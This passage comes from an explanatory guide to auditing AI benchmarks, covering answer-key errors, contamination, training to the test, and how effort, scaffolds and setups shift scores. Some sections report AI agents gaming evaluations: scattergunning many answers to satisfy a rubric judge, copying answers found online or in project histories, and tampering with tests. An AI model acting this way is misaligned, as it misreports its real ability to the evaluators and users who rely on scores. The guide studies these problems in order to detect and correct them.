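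Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed similar, as the formula above predicts when errors affect all models about equally. The old version would probably have been good enough for picking the best mathematics model, but it would have given a badly wrong estimate of how much research-level mathematics AI could do.

The early reviewers probably missed so much because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, and few reviewers will solve a problem from scratch to check its key. By 2026 models could solve many of the problems, so a disagreement between a strong model and the key had become a useful sign of a possible error. Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery, since outsiders can see only a dozen of the problems. But errors can go unnoticed in public problems too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*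 describes how an outside reader noticed that the first public example made no sense as written, apparently before anyone else had reported it. The problem's author agreed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group corrected another public problem in January 2026. Several models had answered the question correctly as written but had been marked wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

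The tasks in SWE-bench come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that the original code fails, without breaking any that the original code passes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

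The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. One task concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs and ignores type hints, which are notes in the code specifying what kind of data a function takes. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description does not contain that name, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

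The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which the best models had almost reached.

Some models had also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning trace shows it recalling that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

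To find out how far this contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw it out. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini reproduced both when given only the task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

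OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It acknowledged that Pro wasn't perfect, but the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, also adopted the test for its public dashboard.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the independent researcher Jonathan Gabor published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, based on an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Gabor agreed with OpenAI about Verified but pleaded with people not to switch to Pro. Many tests hardly checked the feature the task asked for. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. In another, a correct solution fails because the tests date from before the project fixed a bug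 and require an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of".

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

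By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than the faulty tasks should have allowed. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets weak solutions pass. The other 24.7% had faults that tend to make correct solutions fail, which suggests a ceiling of about 75%. Some of those tasks were presumably still solvable, since a model can guess the function name that a test expects. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

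### Auditing benchmarks with AI

OpenAI's audits took several rounds of work by engineers, which few evaluators have the resources for. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tried to do most of this work with an AI agent. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the agent read the instructions, reference answer, grading code and any software the task relied on. It looked for unclear or misleading instructions, an environment that makes the task impossible (such as a missing program), and unfair or incorrect grading.

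It reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. Another 15.1% had only minor ones. The rate varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 24 | 14.1% |
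| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% |

The agent reports some faults that aren't real and misses some that are. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, a more thorough version of the agent that also read records of models' attempts found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. False alarms make the 25.7% too high and missed faults make it too low, so "about a quarter" is a fair but rough summary.

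The low error rate for mathematics is less reliable, because an agent can spot an ambiguous question by reading it but has to solve the problem to catch a wrong answer key. FrontierMath's error rate turned out to be three times as high.

Removing the faulty tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. An auditor that reads failed attempts may be more likely to call a task faulty if models fail it, which could inflate these increases. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that failure alone didn't explain the extra faults it found.

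An audit like this can be cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a similar tool that checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. On another scientific benchmark, the tool found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

A benchmark still needs an audit after careful human review. Terminal-Bench 2's creators spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an AI agent try to cheat on it. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests covered each task, and it gave 15 tasks a low rating. Gabor concluded that ten of these had real problems and two were false alarms, but lacked the expertise to judge the other three. In one task, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files were already in a folder the agent could read, and the tests would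 accept a copy of them.

### Finding bad items from the pattern of scores

Truong and colleagues, at Stanford, look for bad items without reading them first. They start from the results of many models on every item. As in item response theory, they assume that better models are more likely to solve any given item, so success on the item should go together with a high total score. The item-total correlation measures whether it does:

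r = Cov(X, S) / (σ_X σ_S)

The correlation between solving an item and total score is r = Cov(X, S) / (σ_X σ_S), where X is 1 for each model that solves the item and 0 for each that doesn't, S is the model's total score, Cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and only the two weakest solve the item. The covariance is −6, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 14.1, and r is about −0.87. The answer key may be wrong, and the strong models may have lost the mark for giving the right answer.

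Two related statistics compare each item with the other items instead of with the total. Truong and colleagues tested all three statistics on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The statistics took about a minute to compute and found invalid questions much faster than simpler methods, such as picking the items on which models disagree most, but each missed some.

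Experts then reviewed the most suspicious items in nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* gives 84% for the nine benchmarks together, but the paper presents it as the best result.

A good chemistry question can have a negative correlation in a test made up mostly of programming questions if the models that are best at programming are weak at chemistry. The correlation also can't be calculated for a question that every model fails, because the models all get the same score on it, so those questions need a different check.

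### Published verdicts

Evaluators don't have to do all of this themselves. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced in October 2026 that Epoch AI had begun auditing other groups' benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that four new reviews had rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more benchmarks came with too little information for a verdict. These eight are too small and selective a sample to give a general failure rate, but the fact that only one passed is a good reason to look up a benchmark before paying to run it. A favourable verdict can also go out of date. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, even though three engineers had approved every task.

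### A checking procedure

An evaluator should first read the benchmark's changelog and the public list of reported problems, then run a few strong models and at least one weaker one, and save every answer. The evaluator can then focus on reading three groups of items.

The first items to check are those that all the strong models fail, especially if they give the same answer. In a study of MMLU, Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared 12 models on 5,406 questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 69 disputed cases. On a test this easy, agreement among strong models is better evidence of the right answer than the key is. On research problems, models can share a mistake, so their agreement is only a reason to check the item.

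The second group is the items that weak models solve and strong models fail. With only a few models, a list of them is enough in place of a correlation. Not all of these items will be faulty, since a strong model may have run out of tokens, refused the request or been unlucky.

The third group is a random sample of all the items, including those that every model passes. Without it, the evaluator would mostly find errors that lower scores and overlook lenient grading. For passed items, it helps to read the answer and check whether it does what the task describes. The random sample is also the only one of the three that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If 5 of 50 items are faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 3% and 22%. If none are, it could still be as high as about 6%.

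An AI auditor can do the first pass on all three groups, but people who know the subject should settle the disputes. If the auditor is one of the models under comparison, or a close relative of one, it may reject the answer keys to questions that its own family gets wrong. OpenAI's engineers judged each task before seeing the automatic analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. For questions with a single answer, it is better to use a stricter procedure in which two experts solve each question without seeing the key or any model's answer, and a third decides if they disagree.

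How to correct the scores depends on the fault. When Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it could regrade the old answers. Another problem was worded incorrectly, so the group had to run models on the corrected version, which it did for every model that had scored over 10%. If an item can't be repaired, the evaluator should drop it for every model, and decide to do so before seeing which models would gain. The report should give the scores with and without the changes, and the benchmark version.

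Gabor would like benchmarks to publish small fixes the way software projects do, with models rerun only on the tasks that changed. A benchmark maintainer replied in a comment on the post that rerunning old models is slow and that developers often withdraw them, so each correction makes it harder to compare results over time. This hardly matters when choosing between two current models, because both can be run on the corrected test. It matters more when tracking years of progress, and the best course then is to keep the old scores, label them with the benchmark version, and rerun the old models that are still available.

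## Checking for memorised answers and training to the test

A benchmark can overstate what a model can do even if its answer key is correct and its grader is fair. The model may have seen the answers in training, or its developer may have prepared it for that kind of test far more thoroughly than other developers prepared theirs. Before using scores to compare models, an evaluator has to consider how each model could have reached its score.

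### How a score can rise without the ability

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, which can include public benchmarks. Some models could reproduce the original fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example. But models don't remember everything they have trained on. ProgramBench, a coding test, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. The original programs are open source, so their code may well be in the training data. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that a model can have seen the code and still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. So evidence that a model saw an item is not enough to show that its score is too high.

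Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes searches that return a page containing the test question and its answer, which the agent can copy. Even a model trained before the benchmark existed can gain points this way.

A developer can raise a score without any leak by training the model on many tasks like those in the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents one such method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the top 10% of the text. A higher score on a chemistry benchmark, for example, is accurate if the model learned more chemistry, but it overstates the model's knowledge of chemistry if the model mainly got better at choosing among four options.

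Developers can also inflate a score by reporting only the best of many attempts, as Meta could when it tested 27 private variants on Arena. Reporting the best of several runs on a benchmark has the same effect. If a model solves each of 100 items half the time, the best of five runs will typically be about 6 points above its true average. Repeated submissions can even raise a leaderboard score when the model hasn't improved, because each result reveals a little about the hidden answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that take shortcuts, mentions an attack that used this kind of feedback to climb a public leaderboard. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers and runs its own evaluations, says in *Benchmarking methodology* that it averages repeated runs instead of reporting the best one.

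Finally, a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task. Mercor (2026) had to change the AI judge for APEX-Agents, its test of professional work, because of "scattergunning". This is when an agent offers many possible answers so that one matches the rubric. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand, from 337 records of agents' work, and used the labels to improve the judge's instructions. The new judge gives no credit for rubric items met only by scattergunning.

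### What each check can miss

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for long matching strings of words. *BAITBENCH* cites studies showing that this method misses paraphrased items and training sets derived from a benchmark. Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models had no published figures on how much their training data overlapped with their tests. When a developer does report no overlap, the result rules out little beyond word-for-word copies.

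Genuinely new items written after a model finished training can't have been in its training data. The model may still have practised on similar ones, and the new items may be harder than the old, so the evaluator should check whether some models' scores drop much further than others' on the new items. Fresh sets also tend to be small. AIME, the mathematics competition, supplies only 30 questions a year, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Continually adding items that current models fail doesn't solve the problem either. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by the institute's researchers that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

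Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model has memorised the answer to one version of a question, changing the numbers or the wording should expose it. But rewriting can also make a question harder. *HARDEN* (2026) describes a program that searches for rewrites that make models more likely to fail without changing the correct answer. On 200 cases each from tests about finance, biomedical research and contracts, it cut the average accuracy of three Qwen models by 16.1%, 36.3% and 15.6%. The largest model lost about as much as the smallest. Ordinary rewording would cause smaller drops, because the program selects for rewrites that cause failures. Still, the results show that a lower score on rewritten questions needn't mean memorisation. A model that can't have seen the originals is a useful control. If its score drops just as far, the new wording is probably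 harder.

A held-out twin is a second set of items, built like a public benchmark but kept from developers. Private tests may saturate just as soon as public ones, but they make memorisation much less likely. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets works only if the sets match in everything except secrecy. ProgramBench Vetted has 50 held-out tasks based on the same idea as ProgramBench, but Vetto also changed the task design to make the tasks fairer and harder to cheat on. These changes may make it a better test, but they make it harder to tell why a model's scores on the two versions differ.

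Reading transcripts, the records of what a model did during the test, is the best way to catch copying from the web, tampering with tests and scattergunning. It works less well for memorised answers, because a model can recall an answer without writing that it did, and many commercial developers don't release the full reasoning. The evaluator should read transcripts of successful attempts too, as when checking the grading.

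### A winning strategy the test designers didn't want

A model can also invalidate a benchmark without cheating or remembering anything. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated card-based board game ten times and take notes. The score is the better of the last two games. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure, so models were unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026 with *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which reported little evidence of learning.

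GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than earlier models by exploiting one card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same approach, and Epoch AI called it legitimate. But on 22 September Epoch AI banned the card so that it could measure learning across the whole game. It published a score for Astra without the card and reran three other recent models under the new rule. The ban had no significant effect on those three, so Epoch AI left the older models' scores in place.

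The ban makes sense if the aim is to measure how well models manage many parts of a complicated task. But discovering a strategy that every earlier model had missed is also a kind of learning. Epoch AI also changed the rule after seeing which model gained from the card. It plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as well, which is a good solution, though those scores won't appear on the leaderboard.

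The same benchmark shows how much choosing the best result can affect a score. For a few weeks, Epoch AI ran models with two settings for how often they had to summarise their earlier work, and kept the better score. Across five models, the two scores differed by 0.4 to 13.3 percentage points.

### The held-out extension of GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is an obvious candidate for training to the test. As Patwardhan and colleagues explain, OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 tasks and offered a public automated grader. Developers therefore had both practice material and a way to mark it. Mercor has extended the benchmark with held-out tasks and published both scores for five models:

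| Model | Public set | Extension | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable ranked last of the five models on the public set and first on the extension. Training to the test would explain this if the other four had practised more than Fable on tasks like the public ones. GDPval tasks are open-ended, so memorising a single answer wouldn't help much, but a model could learn what the grader tends to reward.

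Harder tasks would explain why every score fell, but not why the order changed. If the new tasks were harder for every model in the same way, Fable would still be last. The new tasks may require different skills, and Fable may be better at those. The public set may also no longer distinguish between the other four models, which are within 1.5 points of one another. When most answers are good, presentation can affect how an AI judge ranks the models, and Fable may have scored lower because of its style.

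Some of the change may be chance. Mercor uses 213 of the public tasks and runs each four times. If the extension were the same size, Fable's 3.5-point lead over Grok on it would be less than one standard error. The 10.9-point difference between their drops would be about 1.8 standard errors, on a cautious estimate that treats the scores as independent. That is suggestive, but Mercor's results page doesn't give the extension's size or any error bars, or explain how the company wrote the new tasks. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* has listed 79.9% as the highest score on the public set, below four of the five public scores in the table. Newer models or different settings might explain the discrepancy.

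The drops are also hard to explain by some developers having trained to the test and others not, because Anthropic made three of the five models and their drops range from 13.3 to 25.6 points. To produce that range, Anthropic would have had to prepare its Opus models for the public tasks much more than it prepared Fable. That is possible, but a difference in ability between the models seems at least as likely.

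Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, since it benefits if public benchmarks look unreliable and private ones look necessary. Its *Off-the-shelf data* advertises ready-made and custom datasets for developers, along with evaluations and help with training. A customer that bought similar tasks for training might also do better on the extension, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

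The table is a good reason not to rank these models by their public GDPval scores, but it is only weak evidence of training to the test. Mercor could get better evidence by having human experts complete both sets, which would show whether the new tasks are harder. Mercor could also test models that finished training before OpenAI released the public tasks. Those models can't have trained on the tasks, so if their scores dropped just as far, training to the test would be an unlikely explanation.

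### Hardt's case for equal preparation

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt doesn't think evaluators can prevent training to the test. In an interview with Quanta Magazine in October 2026, he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats rankings of models, rather than their scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A ranking can hold even when a new test changes the scores, as it did for image classifiers, but it becomes unreliable if one model has been trained to the test and another hasn't.

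Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice matters. They tested 56 language models on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They then compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began reporting training practices that resembled test preparation. To allow for the newer models' larger training budgets, they fitted

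A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

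Another experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally check which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions hadn't changed, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than memorised the answers.

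Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. The equivalent for language models is to give them all the same preparation before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed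 only modestly at first, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

Giving models equal preparation may improve their abilities as well as reveal the ones they already have. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a small mathematics model with versions that various groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. These versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model practice on the test questions. They supplied the correct answer to only one question, and on the others they rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The gap almost disappeared, although one version, which had learned from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. They concluded that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But developers also make reasoning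 models by rewarding them on mathematics problems, so the original may have caught up by learning to reason better during the practice.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. When Wang and Heckel used ordinary training examples instead, one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Equal preparation suits a company that plans to adapt an open model to its own work and needs to know how good the model can become. Someone who will use a model as sold should test it that way, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still the way to judge whether a model is ready to use. They tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, and their method is hard to apply to the leading models because some commercial developers don't make it easy for customers to train their models and many benchmarks no longer come with practice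 items.

For a closed model such as Astra, an evaluator can at least give every candidate the same instructions and a few worked examples, then run the same items in a second format. If one model's lead disappears when the answer options are removed or the layout of a report changes, the lead probably came only from more exposure to the original format.

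## Setting reasoning effort, tools and budget

Besides the answer format, the evaluator decides how long the model may think, which tools it gets, what software operates it and how much the run may cost. Any of these can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

### Why one model has many scores

A reasoning model can do more or less work on the same question, so its results form a curve of score against cost rather than a single score. The curve usually climbs quickly and then levels off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. OpenAI's o3 was an early example. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The extra computing removed about half of the errors.

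The last few points on a benchmark can be expensive. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 65, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable scores 62 at the lower "xhigh" setting, level with its closest rivals.

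More thinking doesn't always cost more, however. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of turn-based games, at six effort levels. These are the results on the standard setup:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |

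Astra had its highest score and lowest cost at maximum effort, probably because a game takes many steps and a model that chooses its moves well needs fewer. Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as at low effort, so an evaluator can't work out the score at one setting from the scores on either side of it.

### How much each setting matters

In a late 2025 study of benchmarking, Epoch AI found that gpt-oss's GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. The scores varied about as much even when Epoch AI changed nothing between runs, so wording and temperature probably matter little when a modern reasoning model answers simple questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range without this qualification, which made the settings look more important than the data showed.

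The scaffold had a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and changed the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. With 500 tasks, 11 points is more than three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Both models are old now, and Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so the gaps on this benchmark may be smaller for newer models.

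The choice of host can matter even more for open models. Epoch AI ran five of them on GPQA Diamond through various companies' servers. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder. Part of this gap reflects unreliable service, because Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published scores. Other faults are harder to notice. One host never received the effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same there at low, medium and high. An evaluator can catch this by checking that the model writes more tokens at higher settings.

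The interface the evaluator uses to send requests can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, the customer service test, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one.

Token and time limits put the models that think longest at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's runs had a default limit of ten minutes per response. In the run that O'Shei describes, Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answers, so that limit could cut off some of them without affecting a faster model's. Unless the evaluation is also meant to measure speed, the evaluator should raise the limits until hardly any answers reach them, and report how many still do.

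Tools can change what a test measures. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could write and run its own code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing it with the scores of human players, who had no such tools.

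Finally, a model can have more than one attempt. If it solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but a client with five different legal memos usually can't.

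Published results sometimes combine several of these settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happens. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%, but they also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort level and kept the better result. The scaffold probably accounts for most of the gain, though the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the reruns.

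### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. The setups differ mainly in what information a model can retain between moves.

Memory is important because the player has to discover each game's rules and loses points if it has to rediscover one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, says the games test how efficiently an agent adapts. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than a human baseline.

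The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the official setup. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept a record of its moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work the game out again at each turn. The software also began to drop the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which meant that in long games Sol could no longer see its early moves.

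OpenAI kept the reasoning from one action to the next. It also stopped deleting old messages and used compaction instead, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI tested the two changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The argument for the adapted setup is that it resembles the product. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products ChatGPT and Codex, a programming tool, both retain reasoning and use compaction. A low score without these features is weak evidence of how the model will do for someone who has them. These features are also general, whereas the scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built was designed for these games.

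The argument against it is that rival models were tested under different conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The objection became more serious in September, when OpenAI announced on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. Astra scored higher on the adapted setup with reasoning turned off (96.7%) than on the standard setup at maximum effort.

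The Next Web's headline goes too far, though. With similar memory features, Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games. On the standard setup alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The new model and the new setup both made a large difference, so comparing 99.9% with 7.8% wrongly attributes the whole gain to the model.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard and an adapted setup. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, where each model must decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The adapted setup measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

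The complaint about rivals also seems out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* for late November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list omits the setup, but Fable scored 79% on the standard one, so its 97.7% must come from another, presumably the adapted setup. The same column still includes GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which is a standard result, so a reader who compares the scores will overestimate the progress since July.

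The order of the two leading models therefore depends on the setup. Fable is almost 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup and about 2 points behind in the other, where both are close to the maximum score. The order may change because Fable is better at keeping its own notes or because OpenAI's models depend more on the reasoning that the standard setup discards, but we can't tell which from the scores.

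### Equal conditions or each model at its best

An evaluator can compare models fairly in two ways. The first is to give every model the same scaffold, tools, prompt and limits. Differences in score then come from the models, or at least from how well they work in that environment. This design suits a company that wants to plug a model into its existing software, which will be the same whichever model it buys.

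Identical conditions can still favour one model. When OpenAI complained about ARC-AGI-3, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had, according to The Decoder. Effort labels can also mislead, because each developer decides what "high" means. Two models set to "high" may use very different amounts of computing, so it is better to match them on cost or time. Practical limits can also restrict the choice of effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. On ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort had added about 2 points.

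The second way is to run each model with the product and settings its developer recommends. The result shows what a customer can get from each company, which is what someone buying a finished product needs to know. But it doesn't show whether the winner has a better model or better software. This method also rewards whoever spends longest adjusting the setup, and Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. An evaluator can limit this by allowing the same amount of adjustment for every model, doing it on separate practice items and fixing the settings before the real run.

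If the budget covers both designs, comparing their results is useful, because a model that does much better in its own product is a poor choice for a company that plans to use it in other software.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Neither design determines how much to spend on each model. If one model costs five times as much per task as another, it may be fairer to give the cheaper one more effort, or five attempts if a program can check the answers. The evaluator can run each model at several settings, plot each one's score against its cost on one chart, and compare the models at the price the user is willing to pay. In the charts OpenAI published for GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's had mostly similar top scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score for much less money. Mowshowitz cautions that OpenAI picked the charts to look that way.

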